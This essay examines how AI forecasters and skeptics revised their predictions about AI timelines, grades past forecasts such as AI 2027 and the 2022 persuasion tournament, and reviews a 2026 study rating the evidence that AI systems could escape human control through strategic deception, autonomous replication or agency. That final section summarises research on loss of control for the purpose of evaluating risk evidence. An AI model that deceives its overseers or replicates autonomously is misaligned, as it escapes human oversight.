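A better version of the prediction might read: "Before March 1, 2029, an AI system that receives only a budget and the name of an experimental field will choose a question, design the experiments and write a paper that two of three outside specialists would accept. People may carry out its laboratory instructions but may not comment on the research." Both sides could assign a probability to that today.

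### How the worriers revised their forecasts

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions, and more openly than almost anyone else. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the median dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By the time of the joint essay, they had pushed these dates back by two to four years. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

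It is worth asking of each revision whether it followed a rule that the forecasters had stated beforehand.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027* comes closest to judging results by rules set in advance, because the predictions they checked were public and specific. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But Lifland and Kokotajlo had not said beforehand how they would combine such grades into their overall figure of 65%, or how much that figure should change anyone's forecast.

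The grade for AI's effect on the speed of software research was only 17%. Second Thoughts had interpreted this as AI providing 17% of the predicted speedup. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the trend was rising about as steeply as expected, but that he and Lifland had since lowered their estimate of where it started. To see how this could produce a low grade, suppose forecasters predict that a speedup will grow from 1.2 to 1.5, then later decide that it was really 1.0 at the start and is 1.25 now. It has made 17% of the predicted gain if measured from the old starting point, but 83% if measured from the new one. A prediction about growth therefore needs a registered starting value and a fixed way of measuring it.

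In November, the measure that had lagged furthest behind the scenario in February was five months ahead of it, based on the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report. AI's contribution may really have jumped, and METR did think that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. But Lifland had also said that nobody can observe this measure directly, so it is more of an educated guess. The change probably reflects both a real increase and the uncertainty of the estimates.

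The forecasters then revised their predictions substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown.

In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters had said in advance that a clear acceleration in METR's time horizons and solid trends in how much AI speeds up coding would count as reasons to change the forecast. METR's report provided closely related evidence, but the forecaster had not said how much a speedup of a given size should change the forecast.

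In August, Lifland and colleagues named a favorite method for predicting when the automated coder would arrive. They took the speedup that AI gives software engineers, subtracted one, estimated how fast the remainder doubles, and extended the trend. The closest equivalent in November used employees' reports of how much AI helps them. It gave mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, the latest date among their main methods. They argued that this method was probably too conservative, though they admitted that the reports might be too optimistic. They may be right, but someone who expected them to keep using the August method would have expected a smaller revision.

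They also used their existing forecasting model, which is closer to following a rule. They left its assumptions unchanged, kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, and got a median of February 2027. Adding a lower estimate for May 2026 moved the date later. The weakness is that the model had made such a speedup very unlikely, so the forecast rests on a small and unusual set of simulations. In the typical one, AI's research taste, or ability to pick good experiments, already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. The shadow evaluations showed nothing like that, though they tested an older public model. Outside evaluators with access to the internal models could test research taste directly, and both sides should want them to.

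Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration was a clearer rule because it was already in effect months before METR's report appeared, and Cotra could simply compare the two.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revisions but thought forecasters should have made much of the adjustment months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His complaint has some merit, because if one report can move a forecast this far, the forecasters either gave too little weight to the earlier evidence or are giving too much to this report. The report's scope is also a reason for caution. Lorica notes that METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

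### How the skeptics revised theirs

On the day the AI Futures Project published its new dates, Kapoor and colleagues charted views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They placed themselves in the "missing quadrant", with people who take both seriously, and placed many AI company leaders in the quadrant of people who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles.

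This is at most a small concession to the worriers. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet and that it could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. They have mainly changed their emphasis, calling AI "transformative" where they used to stress "normal".

They had conceded in advance that recursive self-improvement would count against them, but they never said how much AI has to speed up its own development to qualify. A 1.7-fold speedup might be an early stage of recursive self-improvement or just what a good tool provides. They could keep their thesis after METR's report without breaking their own rule, because they had set no threshold. They should now set one, such as a threefold AI-driven speedup, measured by an outside evaluator and sustained for a year.

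Their "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work is the most useful idea either side has offered this year, because it fits both the mathematical proofs and the rejected research papers. But it could be made to fit any result, because a skeptic can call a task checkable if AI succeeds at it and open-ended if it fails. To prevent this, the two sides could choose 20 tasks that each take a person about a week, and have outsiders label half of them checkable and half open-ended before any agent tries them. The chasm is closing if the difference in success rates between the two groups shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

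The models' recent progress at designing AI evaluations for METR suggests that the gap may already be closing in places. But one task can't show whether it is growing overall.

### Near-term accuracy and long-term claims

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best evidence on whether people who predict the next two years well can also be trusted about the next 50. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts, who answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

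The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
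| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts,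 though there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the risks up to 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero, for AI and for the other risks. The results therefore don't let a worrier argue that superforecasters must be wrong about catastrophe because they were wrong about the Olympiad, or let a skeptic use the superforecasters' general track record to support their low estimates of the risk.

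This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions. The participants were all fairly good forecasters, which makes a correlation hard to detect, and accuracy on questions about hydrogen prices may be a poor measure of anyone's judgment about AI. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, where predicting no change works well. Skeptics and worriers disagree about whether a trend will change course, and a forecaster can do well for years by extending trends without learning anything about that.

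The results should still affect claims about the next few years. Skeptics who rely on superforecasters' doubts about AI capabilities should allow for the size and direction of those misses. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%. If he doesn't, their penalties will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference too small to say much about which group forecasts better.

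### Agreeing on how good the evidence is

People who disagree about a conclusion may still be able to agree on the quality of the studies behind it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried a systematic way of judging that quality in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception, autonomous replication and agency, which includes the ability to act autonomously.

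Three of the researchers rated each study for construct validity, content validity (whether the test covers all the important aspects of the property) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the test). Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. If most ratings were "proceed with caution", the property counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the direction of the result. If at least two were "reasonable" and none was "insufficient", it counted as highly plausible or highly implausible.

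Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", and they stress that this describes the evidence and is not a probability. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. They judged autonomous replication speculative because the two studies of it disagreed. METR's original time-horizon paper, which they counted as evidence of agency, was rated "caution" on all three criteria, and one rater considered its construct validity insufficient.

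All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 ratings, two of three agreed on nearly all the rest, and only one rating split them three ways. That sounds good, but 79% of the individual ratings were "caution", so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time, and raters who gave out the same mix of ratings at random would have agreed about 64% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 0.24 when calculated from the unrounded figures, which is only fair agreement. Uuk and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for lopsided ratings, which estimates chance agreement at about 18% and gives 0.67. Both results are valid, but they rest on different estimates of chance agreement.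 The raters usually gave similar ratings but seldom agreed on which studies were better or worse than the rest.

The review suggests that rating evidence is easier than agreeing on a conclusion, but it is not a strong test. All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, so the review can't show whether a skeptic and a worrier would agree. The raters also saw the same AI-generated lists of possible flaws, which may have brought their ratings closer together. When Uuk and colleagues repeated the exercise with slightly stricter and slightly more lenient standards, the verdict on the evidence for agency ranged from "speculative" to "highly plausible".

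A skeptic and a worrier could also agree on every rating and still draw opposite conclusions. The skeptic takes "weakly plausible" to mean that nobody has shown the danger to be real. The worrier can answer that tests of the most dangerous abilities can't be fully realistic without being dangerous themselves, so she would expect weak evidence whether or not the danger is real. The studies also cover only models available up to mid-2025, and agents have entered real outside systems since then.

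The method would be more useful if people applied it before the results came in. For each registered test, one skeptic and one worrier could rate the three kinds of validity from the design alone and publish their ratings with the prediction. If both call the design reasonable, neither can easily dismiss the outcome. If one calls it insufficient, they can fix the test while it is still easy to change.
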